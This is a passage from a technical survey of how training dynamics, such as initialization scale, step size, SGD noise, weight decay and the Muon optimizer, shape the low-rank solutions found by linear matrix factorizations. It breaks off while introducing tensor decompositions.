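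In wide, shallow factorizations, most weight settings that fit the measurements are poor solutions, so the training procedure matters and volume cannot explain the low rank. This does not establish claim 2, because the theorems do not involve the order in which singular values grow. It also does not establish claim 3, that no static rule can predict the outcome. Nuclear norm minimisation, for example, is a static rule that also recovers low-rank matrices from measurements of this kind.

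### Why depth helps it

A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank 1, because each factor stretches some directions more than others and, over many factors, one direction dominates. For 2×2 matrices with independent Gaussian entries, each extra factor roughly halves the ratio of the second singular value to the first in the long run. The ratio falls by about 13% per factor for 5×5 matrices and by only about 0.5% for 100×100 matrices. A wider factorization therefore needs more layers before the effect becomes strong.

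Alexander and colleagues used this effect to prove that Guess and Check succeeds at large depth. Their theorem applies to linear factorizations and a target matrix of rank 1 and Euclidean norm 1. The prior is Gaussian, but every draw is rescaled so that the product matrix also has norm 1. The measurements must satisfy the restricted isometry property for matrices of rank up to 2.

Under these conditions, most draws are nearly rank 1. The difference between such a draw and the target is nearly a matrix of rank at most 2, and a large difference of this kind would change the measurements. Such a draw must therefore be close to the target if it fits the measurements. The probability that Guess and Check fails to generalize is at most of order $1/N$, where $N$ is the depth.

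The experiments on both effects used a 5×5 target matrix of rank 1 and norm 1, with 15 measurements and eight trials for each setting. Such a matrix has 25 entries, but eight independent numbers determine it once its norm is fixed. At depth 2, Guess and Check got worse as width increased, until it did no better than chance, while gradient descent did well at every width. With the width fixed at 5, Guess and Check improved with depth and approached the accuracy of gradient descent. The experiments stopped at ten layers because gradient descent became too slow beyond that.

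The same pattern appeared with linear, tanh and leaky ReLU activations, although gradient descent did less well with leaky ReLU, which the theorems do not cover. With the more common ReLU activation, random draws fitted the data too rarely for Guess and Check to be practical.

Both theorems contain unspecified constants, so they guarantee something only when the width or depth is large enough. The width theorem also leaves open whether a much stricter threshold for fitting could make Guess and Check succeed at a given width. The theorems do not provide a clean comparison of width and depth, because only the depth theorem rescales the product matrix, which gives the prior the correct norm in advance. The depth theorem also covers only rank-1 targets, which match the kind of matrix that deep random products favour.

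### What this means for trajectory plots

Depth can thus produce low rank independently of the training dynamics. A very deep factorization can end near rank 1 because most of its weight settings have products near rank 1, whatever order the singular values grew in. The product of ordinary random initial weights is also near rank 1 at such depths, so one singular value may already dominate before training starts. A plot that ends with one large singular value and many small ones is not enough to show that the training dynamics caused the low rank.

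The static effect is unlikely to explain the depth-3 completion experiments with 100×100 layers described earlier, because a product of three random matrices of that size is far from rank 1. It also cannot explain the 2×2 runs of Shin and Yun's type, because those runs started from the same product matrix at every depth and the deeper ones still ended closer to rank 1. For factorizations with many narrow layers, however, showing that training contributes to the low rank requires a control, such as a matched starting product or a comparison with random weights that fit the same data.

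## What happens when only the initialization, step size or noise changes?

A useful control is to train the same factorization on the same data several times, changing only the starting weights, the step size or the noise, so that the set of exact fits stays fixed. If only the path changes, the result bears only on claim 1, that singular values grow in an order set by training. Testing claim 2, that this order decides which fit training reaches, requires an endpoint that can change too, which is impossible in the many experiments that use fully observed targets.

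### Large starting weights and the lazy regime

In the lazy regime, the weights change so little relative to their starting size that a factorization behaves like a model without layers. At depth 2, gradient flow moves the product matrix according to

$$\dot W = -\left(W_2W_2^{\top}G + G\,W_1^{\top}W_1\right).$$

If the weights start large, a small relative change is enough to fit the data, so $W_2W_2^{\top}$ and $W_1^{\top}W_1$ stay almost constant. For a wide factorization with independent Gaussian weights, both are close to $\tau$ times the identity, where $\tau = s^2k$, $s$ is the standard deviation of the weights and $k$ is the width. The equation then becomes $\dot W \approx -2\tau G$, which is depth-1 gradient flow at a different speed.

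Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, derived a formula that covers both large and small starting weights:

$$\dot\sigma_r \approx -2\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \tau^2}\;u_r^{\top}Gv_r.$$

A singular value well above $\tau$ follows the balanced depth-2 equation, while one well below $\tau$ moves at a speed that does not depend on its size. Both behaviors can therefore occur in one run. When the width is much larger than the matrix dimensions, every singular value starts below $\tau$, so the singular vectors have time to align before any singular value speeds up.

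In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) solved a related case exactly, assuming two layers, whitened inputs and a starting imbalance $W_2^{\top}W_2 - W_1W_1^{\top} = \lambda I$. When the singular vectors are aligned, their solution obeys the same equation with $\tau = |\lambda|/2$. The product matrix can start at zero for any $\lambda$, so we can change the regime without changing the starting product. The table shows when singular values with targets 4, 2 and 1 reach half their final size, starting from a zero product.

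| $\tau$ | Target 4 | Target 2 | Target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.12 | 2.07 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |

In the lazy limit, all three singular values have covered the same fraction of the distance to their targets at any given time. Claim 1 therefore fails for large enough $\tau$, even though the factorization still has two layers. The singular values end at 4, 2 and 1 in every run, so only their paths change.

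The layers themselves do end up different. Dominé and colleagues show that with a large imbalance, the larger layer stays close to a multiple of the identity and the smaller one holds the structure of the task. This difference between layers can affect later learning. They trained networks on a table of living things and their features, then taught them a new feature using a single item. Networks with $\lambda = 0$ extended the feature to related items, but those with a large negative $\lambda$ did not, even though their product matrices were the same before they learned the new feature.

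### Noisy targets and early stopping

Tu and colleagues used their formula to study recovering a low-rank $d \times d$ matrix $M$ from a fully observed noisy copy, $M + E$. In the lazy regime, the product is on average a growing fraction of $M + E$. Signal and noise enter at the same rate, so no stopping time gives a small error. With a smaller $\tau$, the singular values that carry the signal cross the threshold first and finish growing before the noise has much effect.

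In a simulation with a rank-5 target, test error was lowest during the short interval after the five largest singular values had converged and before the rest had. Across many widths and starting scales, the matrix product at the best stopping time had roughly the right rank in the active regime and too high a rank in the lazy regime. Runs further from the lazy regime reached lower errors but took longer.

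The boundary of the lazy regime lies where $\tau$ is about as large as the target's largest singular value, which grows in proportion to $d$ in the setting Tu and colleagues study. If the entries of the starting product must also stay small, the lazy regime requires a width above about $d^2$, or 10,000 for a 100×100 matrix. They suggest that this width requirement is why the lazy regime is rare in practice.

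The order of growth improves the result here only because training stops early. If training continued, both regimes would fit $M + E$, including the noise.

### When the starting scale changes the completed matrix

When some entries are hidden, changing only the initialization can change the endpoint. In the 2×2 problem with 2, 2 and 4 observed and the top left entry hidden, suppose training starts from $W_1 = 0$ and $W_2 = \sqrt\lambda\,I$. For very large $\lambda$, training is lazy and the hidden entry stays near 0, which gives an effective rank of 1.52. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the top singular component fits the data alone and the hidden entry approaches 1, which gives rank 1. The observed entries, the depth and the starting product are the same in both cases.

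The single-measurement problem $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$ shows the change in order more clearly. With the same kind of start, the endpoint follows the formula of Woodworth and colleagues, with $\tau$ in place of $2\alpha^2$. For large $\lambda$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ grow together in a nearly constant ratio and training ends near (1, 2). For small $\lambda$, $x_2$ gets far ahead of $x_1$ and training ends near (0, 2.5). This supports claim 2, because the relative growth and the endpoint change together, but not claim 3, because the formula is a static rule.

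Experiments with random starting weights give the same result. In the 4×4 completion problem of Bai and colleagues, described earlier, the rank-3 solution emerged as they lowered the variance of the starting weights from 1 to $10^{-16}$. In the 100×100 problems of Arora and colleagues, dividing the starting standard deviation by only 2 or 4 lowered the effective rank at depth 2.

Arora and colleagues' runs were already far from the lazy regime. Their standard deviation of 0.001 and width of 100 give $\tau = 0.0001$, although this width is too small for the theorem of Tu and colleagues to apply directly. A depth-2 result can therefore still depend on the initialization scale outside the lazy regime. Arora and colleagues think depth 2 might match depth 3, but only with starting weights far smaller than people normally use.

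### Steps too large to settle

With step size $\eta$, gradient descent is unstable at minima where the largest curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, because each step overshoots by more than the last. In many neural networks, the largest curvature rises during training to about this limit and then hovers there while the loss falls unevenly, a behavior called the edge of stability.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* analyses what happens when even the flattest solution is too sharp for the step size. With balanced layers and a fully observed target, the relevant curvature for a target singular value $\mu_i$ is

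$$S_i = N\mu_i^{2-2/N}.$$

A singular value with $S_i$ above $2/\eta$ cannot converge. Within a limited range of step sizes, it alternates between one value below its target and one above. Singular values with smaller targets can still converge. Larger steps lead to longer cycles, then chaos and finally divergence.

The main experiment fitted a 50×50 matrix with singular values 10, 9.5 and 9 at depth 3. The formula gives step-size thresholds of about 0.0309, 0.0331 and 0.0356. As the step size passed each threshold, one more singular value began to oscillate permanently. At a step size of 0.032, the balanced update makes the largest singular value alternate between about 8.5 and 11.3, while the other two converge.

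Larger targets therefore start to oscillate at smaller step sizes, but this order is different from the order of growth in claim 1. The oscillations also provide no evidence for claim 2, because only one product matrix fits the target. Lowering the step size would let the singular values settle at 10, 9.5 and 9.

Large steps do change which weights produce that matrix. Gradient descent just below the stability limit can settle while the layers are still unbalanced, but sustained oscillation drives the imbalance to zero. Training then oscillates around the flattest weights that give the product matrix, which the data already determine.

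By the same formula, the curvature at the balanced solution for a target of 10 rises from 20 at depth 2 to about 65 at depth 3 and about 126 at depth 4. A step size of 0.05 is therefore stable at depth 2 but not at depth 3, so runs at different depths with the same step size may also differ in stability. Such a difference is unlikely to explain the completion results of Arora and colleagues, since lowering the learning rate did not noticeably change them.

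When many solutions fit, even a stable step size can affect the endpoint. In the earlier example, $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$, suppose each unknown is written as a product of two equal parameters and both products start at 0.01. Gradient flow ends near (0.16, 2.42). Gradient descent with a step size of 0.05, about half the stability limit there, ends near (0.20, 2.40). A finite step multiplies a parameter by $1 + z$ where gradient flow would multiply it by about $e^z$. The shortfall is greater for larger $z$, so it slows $x_2$, which grows faster, more than $x_1$. The shift is small but in the direction claim 2 predicts.

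### Random batches

The random batches of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) add noise to the path. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, modelled this noise for networks that learn a target matrix from fresh random inputs. They treat training as a continuous process with a random term. If the layers are balanced and the singular vectors match those of the target, each component follows its own equation:

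$$d\sigma = \left[N\sigma^{2-2/N}(\mu - \sigma) + \text{a small correction}\right]dt + \sqrt{D(\sigma)}\,dB.$$

The first term is the usual singular-value equation, and $B$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The strength of the noise is

$$D(\sigma) = \frac{\eta N^2}{b}\left[2(\mu-\sigma)^2 + q^2\right]\sigma^{4-4/N},$$

where $b$ is the batch size and $q$ is the standard deviation of any noise in the labels.

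The noise is weak while $\sigma$ is small. Without label noise, it also vanishes when $\sigma$ reaches its target, because every example then has zero error. It peaks in between, at 50% of the target for depth 2 and 62.5% for depth 6. Strong noise in a component therefore indicates that the network is learning that component.

Corlouer and colleagues compared gradient descent with SGD in a depth-6 network whose target had five nonzero singular values. Both methods learned these values in descending order, with plateaus in the loss, but SGD took longer. The experiment did not impose balance or alignment, so the order in claim 1 held despite SGD's noise and some departure from the theory's assumptions.

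The model predicts the order of learning better than the timing. In another comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn every component, while a simulation of the continuous equation took about 30. The continuous equation therefore omits something that slows SGD considerably. Corlouer and colleagues say that neglecting finite step sizes is a limitation.

The model predicts that SGD without label noise ends exactly where gradient flow does. In the experiments, the largest component concentrated at its target without label noise and fluctuated around it with label noise. For a depth-4 network with a target of 1, a learning rate of 0.005, a batch size of 1 and a label-noise variance of 0.1, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.03 for these fluctuations.

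Only the target matrix fits the noiseless data exactly, so the agreement between endpoints does not show that noise is unimportant when there are many exact fits. Corlouer and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Pesme and colleagues that SGD noise leads to sparser solutions than gradient flow in diagonal linear networks. But they also cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues in which convolutional networks and transformers, trained on fresh data, reached the same solution whether noise was switched from high to low or kept low throughout.

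### Weight decay and jumps to lower rank

Adding an explicit penalty changes the loss itself, so weight decay does not fit the controlled comparison as neatly. It penalises the sum of squared weights, multiplied by a strength $\kappa$. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* uses the fact that, for a given product matrix, the smallest possible penalty is

$$\kappa N\sum_r \sigma_r^{2/N}.$$

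At depth 2, this is proportional to the nuclear norm. At greater depths it can create several local minima with different ranks, and plain gradient descent may get stuck at one whose rank is too high.

The paper proves that SGD can jump from such a minimum to one of lower rank but cannot jump back, provided the penalty and the step size are small enough. To see why it cannot return, add weight decay to the singular-value equation for balanced layers:

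$$\dot\sigma_r = -N\sigma_r^{2-2/N}\,u_r^{\top}Gv_r - 2N\kappa\sigma_r.$$

At depth 3 or more, the first term shrinks faster than the second as $\sigma_r$ approaches zero, so small enough singular values decay. With a gradient component of −1 and $\kappa = 0.1$, a depth-3 singular value below 0.008 shrinks instead of growing. At depth 2 both terms are proportional to $\sigma_r$, so there is no such threshold.

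SGD can jump to a lower rank if it happens to draw observed entries from only a few columns for a long time, while weight decay shrinks the weights for the other columns almost to zero. Such a run of draws is very unlikely, so the jump can take extremely long to occur. If training continues indefinitely, SGD eventually falls to rank 1 or below, even when the true matrix has a higher rank.

The experiments completed a 2×2 matrix with 1 in both diagonal entries, $\epsilon$ in the bottom left and the top right hidden. The matrix has rank 1 only if the hidden entry is $1/\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, a depth-3 factorization trained with strong weight decay and large steps jumped to nearly rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. At various times, the experimenters started branches from this run with weak decay and small steps so that the model could fit the data. Branches from before the jump ended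 at rank 2, and those from after it ended at rank 1. In a harder version with $\epsilon = 0.1$, all five depth-4 factorizations jumped within 5,000 steps, while none of the five depth-3 ones did.

Here the final solution did change, and the penalty alone does not predict which solution training reaches. For $\epsilon = 0.25$ at depth 3, the sum $\sum_r\sigma_r^{2/3}$ is about 2.62 for the rank-1 fit but only about 1.98 for the rank-2 fit with 0.5 in the hidden position. With weak decay, choosing the exact fit with the smallest penalty would therefore give rank 2, yet the later branches ended at rank 1.

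This is evidence that the path matters, but not for the mechanism in claim 2, in which training fits the data before the singular value can grow. Here the rank fell because one singular value collapsed.

When a network trained with weight decay ends at low rank, the result is not clean evidence about implicit regularization, which by definition involves no added penalty. Weight decay creates separate minima and pushes small singular values towards zero. It also sustains the noise, because without weight decay every observed entry would have zero error at an exact fit and SGD would stop moving. We need a matching run without the penalty to tell how much of the effect is implicit.

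## What happens when an optimizer equalises the growth of singular values?

Gradient descent learns large singular values first partly because it takes larger steps in directions where the gradient is larger. Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes that difference in step size. Developers now use it to train large language models because it is fast. Muon is useful for testing claim 2, that the order of growth decides which fit training reaches, because it changes how the singular values grow without changing the set of exact fits.

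For each weight matrix, Muon keeps a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, and splits it into singular components $\sum_r s_r u_r v_r^{\top}$. It then sets every nonzero $s_r$ to 1 and steps along $-\sum_r u_r v_r^{\top}$. In the 2×2 completion problem with observed entries 2, 2 and 4, the first gradient has singular values of about 4.83 and 0.83. Gradient descent's first step therefore goes almost six times as far along the first singular direction as along the second, while Muon's goes equally far along both.

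Computing an exact singular value decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result by applying a polynomial to the matrix five times. Theorists usually study an idealized version, spectral descent, which drops the momentum and sets the update's singular values to exactly 1.

### Equal speeds, smaller targets first

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, compare the two methods on a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs, balanced layers and aligned singular vectors. If a singular value $\theta$ of the product matrix has target $\lambda$, then up to a rescaling of time,

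$$\text{gradient flow: } \dot\theta = \theta(\lambda - \theta), \qquad \text{spectral descent: } \dot\theta = \sqrt\theta\,\mathrm{sign}(\lambda - \theta).$$

The second equation follows from how the singular values of the individual layers change. Both layers have the same singular value $a$, with $\theta = a^2$. Under gradient flow, $a$ changes at a rate proportional to $a(\lambda - \theta)$. Spectral descent keeps only the sign of that expression, so $a$ changes at a constant rate and $\theta$ grows as the square of time.

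Suppose the targets are 4 and 1 and both singular values start near zero. Under spectral descent, both follow $t^2/4$ until time 2, when they equal 1. The one with the smaller target stops there, and the other reaches 4 at time 4. Under gradient flow, as in the earlier examples, the one with the larger target finishes first.

Spectral descent therefore reverses the order in which the singular values reach their targets. It also removes the long wait at the start, because shrinking the initial weights barely changes the finishing times. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, likewise find that Muon learns the top singular vectors at the same rate and completes the smallest singular values first. Claim 1, that singular values grow in an order set by training, thus needs to be qualified, because the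 order depends on the optimizer as well as on the factorization and its target.

Greater depth makes the finishing times more similar. At depth $N$ they are proportional to $\lambda^{1/N}$, so for targets 4 and 1 their ratio is 2 at depth 2 and 1.15 at depth 10. Under gradient flow, greater depth instead makes the singular values rise at more separate times.

Spectral descent learns small components of the target sooner than gradient flow does, but it also removes components that are not in the target sooner, so its preference for low rank is not simply weaker. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* also considers singular values whose target is zero. At depth 2, gradient flow takes 50 units of time to shrink such a singular value from 0.01 to 0.005 and never removes it completely. Spectral descent brings it to exactly zero in finite time, so the rank of the product matrix can fall during training.

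With every entry observed, both methods end at the target matrix. These results show only that the path changed.

### The same problem with a different answer

When many solutions fit the data, equalising growth can change which one training reaches. The earlier measurement $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$ is an example, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ on the diagonal of a factorized matrix that starts at a tiny multiple of the identity. Gradient flow favours $x_2$ and ends near (0, 2.5). Under spectral descent, the two values grow at the same speed, so training ends at (1.67, 1.67), whatever the depth. Both methods have the same measurement, exact solutions and starting point, so the different endpoints are good evidence for claim 2 in a simple model.

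Spectral descent can even change hidden entries without a factorization. In the 2×2 completion problem, let $b$ and $c$ be the remaining errors in the off-diagonal and bottom right entries. The negative gradient is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&b\\b&c\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{and the step is along} \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{c^2+4b^2}}\begin{pmatrix}-c&2b\\2b&c\end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden entry falls exactly as fast as the bottom right entry rises. If the matrix starts at zero and the steps are tiny, training ends with the hidden entry at −4. Both singular values are then 4.47, so the effective rank is 2, the highest possible. Gradient descent without factorization leaves the hidden entry at 0. With two factors and tiny initial values, gradient descent moves the hidden entry towards 1, which gives rank 1.

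### Learning a shared structure

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath tested whether such differences affect generalization in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026). Their routing task has seven input domains and seven output domains, which stand in for sources such as text, images and sound. Each input domain represents the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of four perpendicular vectors. The network must map each number to a fixed output vector, whichever domains are involved.

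Every input domain has its own linear encoder and every output domain its own linear decoder, but all of them share a 64×64 hidden layer. Training covers only the pairs that connect input domain $j$ to output domain $j$ or $j+1$, which is 14 of the 49 possible pairs. The hidden layer is large enough to memorize these pairs separately. The network can also fit them by translating every input into a common code, and only this second solution works for the other 35 pairs.

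SGD and spectral descent both fitted the training pairs perfectly, but only SGD generalized to the unseen pairs. The hidden layer trained with SGD had approximate rank 4, which matches the four numbers, while spectral descent produced a much higher effective rank with a long tail of smaller singular values. Since both methods had finished fitting the data, they differed in the solutions they reached and not just in how fast they learned.

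This experiment supports claim 2 less directly than the two-variable example does. Changing the optimizer alters the order of learning, but it also alters the size and direction of every step, and any of these could have affected the result. The experiment does not support claim 3, that no static rule predicts the outcome, because the rule "choose the fit with the lowest-rank hidden layer" would predict the solution that SGD found.

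In a second experiment, a small transformer learned to count in steps of various sizes around a cycle of eight numbers. After training on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, the SGD-trained model predicted sequences with a step of −2 almost as well as those with a step of 2, while the Muon-trained model did poorly on −2. Dragutinović and colleagues then tried to help Muon find shared representations by imposing an order on training. Ordering the data did not help, but making the weights learn in a set order did. The intervention on the weights is closer to a test of claim 2 because it restores an order while keeping the optimizer.

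### When learning one feature first is harmful

An optimizer that learns the strongest feature first will do badly if the strongest feature is misleading. To test this, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so a convolutional network could classify the training images from either the handwriting or the pixel. To see which feature the network relied on, they removed the pixel at test time or moved it to the position for a different digit.

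At the original brightness, SGD used the handwriting alone for longer than Muon did, and its final network relied more on the handwriting than on the pixel. Muon's final network relied more on the pixel. SGD also reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel, but Muon overtook it as the experimenters made the pixel brighter.

Dragutinović and colleagues explain both results by the strength of the features. When the handwriting is the stronger feature, SGD learns it first, which keeps it from relying on the pixel. When the pixel is stronger, SGD learns the pixel first, whereas Muon learns both together. So neither optimizer is better in general at avoiding misleading features. The comparison across brightness levels uses peak accuracy, which a network may reach before training ends, so it reflects the benefit of well-timed stopping as well as differences between the final solutions.

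### A preference for flat spectra?

If every step has equal singular values, the learned matrix might also end up with nearly equal ones, called a flat spectrum. Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) examined this with random measurements of low-rank matrices in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*. An AI system wrote almost all of the paper, under human review.

In ten problems with 10×10 matrices and six measurements each, Muon's solutions had 1.29 to 2.02 times the smallest possible nuclear norm, and 1.59 times on average. They also had flatter spectra than the minimum-nuclear-norm fits in all ten. Their spectral entropy was higher by 1.08 on average, which corresponds to nearly three times the effective rank. In a 20×20 problem with 50 measurements, the ratio of nuclear norms was 1.44.

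These results show that Muon does not simply minimise the nuclear norm, but they do not isolate the effect of equalising the steps. Gradient descent on an unfactorized matrix does not minimise the nuclear norm either. The important comparison is with gradient descent that takes steps of the same length as Muon's, which would show whether step length alone explains the result. Beneventano and colleagues state that this norm-matched gradient descent does not reproduce Muon's behaviour, but they do not describe the set-up or report any numbers.

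Their theory analyses a simplified process that keeps taking equalised steps while fitting the measurements exactly. The measurements determine how fast each singular value shrinks, so the theory does not guarantee a flat spectrum. If singular values of 3, 1 and 1 all shrink by 0.5, they become 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the spectrum becomes less even. It flattens only if the larger singular values shrink sufficiently faster than the smaller ones.

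Experiments on larger models had mixed results. In a GPT-style language model with 124 million parameters, Muon produced flatter spectra than AdamW, a widely used optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Small language models reached a lower validation loss with Muon, but a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 did better with AdamW. Beneventano and colleagues suggest that flat updates help when a task needs many singular directions and may hurt when it needs only a few. They did not test this by varying the number of useful directions, and language and vision models differ in many other ways.

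### Noise brings the order back

The equation for spectral descent assumes that each step uses all the training data. Jacobs and Burkholz show that training on small random batches can restore ordered learning, even though the optimizer still equalises the growth of singular values at each step.

Averaging the sign of a noisy number recovers some information about its size. Suppose an error of 0.1 comes with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The noisy value is positive only slightly more often than negative, so its average sign is about 0.08. For an error of 0.2, the average is about 0.16. When the noise is much larger than the error, the average step is roughly proportional to the error, as in gradient descent.

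Jacobs and Burkholz model the noise variance as proportional to the loss, so that the noise fades as the network fits the data. For strong noise at depth 2, their equation becomes, after another rescaling of time,

$$\dot\theta = \sqrt\theta\,(\lambda - \theta), \qquad \theta(t) = \lambda\tanh^2\!\left(\tfrac12\sqrt\lambda\,t\right)$$

from a start near zero. Targets 4 and 1 reach half their final size at times 0.88 and 1.76, so the larger one comes first again. But there is still no long wait before either of them rises. At depth $N$ the factor $\sqrt\theta$ becomes $\theta^{1-1/N}$, which approaches the factor $\theta$ in two-layer gradient flow as depth increases.

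The effect was stronger in simulation than in this equation. Jacobs and Burkholz trained two-layer factorizations on a 10×10 target of rank 5. Spectral descent learned the five singular values in parallel when each batch contained all 2,000 examples, but one after another, with clear delays, when each batch contained a single example. They suggest the equation misses these delays because its noise is equally strong in every direction, whereas the noise from a small batch has low rank.

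Only one matrix fits that target, so a separate experiment tested whether noise changes the endpoint. It used a diagonal network of depth 20 with 100 unknown coefficients, five of which were nonzero, and 40 training examples. Full-batch spectral descent reached a low training loss but gave many coefficients nonzero values. Training on one example at a time recovered the five true coefficients, and so did adding Gaussian noise to the full-batch gradient. At depth 2, noise moved the result closer to the true coefficients but did not fully recover them.

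The order of learning and the endpoint thus change together, as claim 2 predicts. But Jacobs and Burkholz also derive a static rule for the noisy case. As the starting weights shrink to zero, training finds the exact fit that minimises $\sum_i |x_i|^{1+1/N}$. For $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$, this gives the following endpoints:

| Training method | Exact fit reached from a vanishing start |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow, depth 2 or more | (0, 2.5) |
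| Spectral descent without noise, any depth | (1.67, 1.67) |
| Spectral descent with strong noise, depth 2 | (0.56, 2.22) |
| Spectral descent with strong noise, depth 3 | (0.29, 2.35) |
| Spectral descent with strong noise, depth 20 | (0.000002, 2.5) |

Small batches do not always restore the order. Dragutinović and colleagues also ran spectral descent with mini-batches in the routing task, and it still did not reach the shared solution. The order returns only if the mini-batch noise is large compared with the gradient, and that depends on the task and the stage of training as well as the batch size.

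Jacobs and Burkholz found that smaller batches also led to lower effective rank when they trained larger networks with Muon. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the effective rank of the product of two attention matrices rose by about 42% from the smallest batch size to the largest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank of the layers by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when the learning rate increased with it. The language models all processed the same amount of text, so those with larger batches took fewer steps, which could account for part of the difference.

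### Does each optimizer have its own norm?

A defender of static accounts can reply that changing the optimizer merely changes which norm training minimises. Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given Euclidean length. Spectral descent does the same among steps with a given spectral norm (the largest singular value). Both are forms of steepest descent, and each might favour solutions that are small in its own norm.

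The two small examples above fit this reply. The solution of $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$ whose largest entry is smallest is (1.67, 1.67). In the completion problem, filling in −4 gives a spectral norm of 4.47. No other completion has a smaller one, because the spectral norm is at least the length of any row, and the row (2, 4) has length 4.47.

The main theoretical support comes from classification. With the usual losses, a linear classifier that separates the training examples can always lower its loss by scaling up its weights. The weights therefore grow without limit, and theorists ask which direction they approach. A max-margin direction maximizes the lowest score on any training example, with the norm of the weights held fixed. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) describes earlier proofs that gradient descent approaches the max-margin direction for the Euclidean norm and that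 spectral descent attains the largest margin for the spectral norm.

Suppose one training example gives a weight matrix $W$ the score $2W_{11} + W_{22}$. The highest-scoring matrix of Euclidean norm 1 has diagonal entries in the ratio 2 to 1, while the highest-scoring matrix of spectral norm 1 is the identity, whose diagonal entries are equal. The two norms therefore lead to different predictions for the two optimizers, and both predictions are correct.

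But Wu and colleagues prove that the version of Muon used in practice approaches the Euclidean direction in this setting. Before applying its polynomial, Muon divides the gradient $G$ by $\|G\|_F + \varepsilon$, where the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. As training lowers the loss, the gradient eventually becomes much smaller than $\varepsilon$. The polynomial's input is then tiny, so the polynomial acts almost like multiplication by a constant and the step becomes nearly proportional to the gradient. In their experiments, this change happened earlier with a larger $\varepsilon$. The default is only $10^{-7}$, so the limit may have little bearing on training runs that stop long before the gradient is that small.

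Without $\varepsilon$, the standard five applications of the polynomial lead to neither the Euclidean nor the spectral direction. In the one-example problem, the ratio of the diagonal entries settles between 5/9 and 3/4, whereas the Euclidean rule gives 2 and the spectral rule gives 1. The norm that an optimizer approximately follows in theory can therefore be a poor predictor of where it ends up.

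The spectral norm can also fail to single out one solution. If we add the equation $x_3 = 10$ to $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$, every diagonal solution with $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −10 and 10 has a spectral norm of 10. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) had the same problem in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, which studies classification with some wrong labels. They had to analyse how each training example's influence changes during training to find which max-margin direction spectral descent approaches.

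In Braun and colleagues' model, each input combined a useful signal with a misleading rank-1 component specific to that example. When the misleading components shared a singular direction, spectral descent generalized almost perfectly and gradient descent performed close to chance. When they pointed in many different directions, gradient descent did much better than spectral descent. The analysis does not establish claim 3, because the formulas it derives are for the final directions.

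For regression, a small example shows that spectral descent need not minimise the spectral norm even when the steps are infinitely small. Put three unknowns on the diagonal of an unfactorized matrix, start at zero, and require

$$3x_1 - x_2 = 3, \qquad x_2 + x_3 = 5.$$

Spectral descent ends at (1.83, 2.5, 2.5), the fit with the smallest spectral norm. Multiplying the second equation by 0.2 leaves the set of exact fits unchanged, but training then ends at (1.6, 1.8, 3.2), where the spectral norm is 3.2 instead of 2.5. This happens because the error in the first equation initially dominates the gradient of $x_2$, so $x_2$ decreases while $x_3$ increases. By the time $x_2$ starts to increase, $x_3$ is already larger, and it stays larger for the rest of training.

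Both runs use the same optimizer, starting point and set of exact fits, so no rule that compares only the finished solutions, even one that includes the starting point, can predict both endpoints. This is evidence for claim 3 under spectral descent, although a rule that also uses each equation's weight in the loss could still predict both. The evidence does not carry over to gradient descent, because the same rescaling would not change the endpoint of gradient flow, either in this unfactorized problem or in a diagonal network.

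## Do the components of tensors behave like singular values?

All the trajectories so far come from matrices or from diagonal models that behave like them, so stepwise growth might depend on special properties of the singular value decomposition. We can test this with tensors, which are arrays with any number of axes. The number of axes is the tensor's order, so a matrix has order 2. A general tensor of order 3 or more has no decomposition with all the properties of the singular value decomposition, but we can still build it from simple pieces and train those pieces by gradient descent.

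### Pieces that need not be perpendicular

The components are outer products of vectors. The outer product $a\otimes b\otimes c$ of three vectors is the order-3 tensor with entries $a_ib_jc_k$. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it, which for a matrix is the ordinary rank.

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of as few outer products as possible, with perpendicular directions. Most 2×2×2 tensors have no such decomposition, because it would have too few adjustable numbers. A 2×2 matrix has four entries, and its decomposition has four adjustable numbers (two angles and two strengths). A 2×2×2 tensor has eight entries, but two outer products with perpendicular directions along every axis have only five adjustable numbers (three angles and two strengths).

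Keeping the largest $r$ singular components also gives the best rank-$r$ approximation of a matrix. For a tensor, a best approximation may not exist. Let $T$ have 1 in positions (1,1,2), (1,2,1) and (2,1,1), and 0 elsewhere. Its rank is 3. With $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (0,1)$, the rank-2 tensor

$$n\left(a+\tfrac bn\right)\otimes\left(a+\tfrac bn\right)\otimes\left(a+\tfrac bn\right) - n\,a\otimes a\otimes a$$

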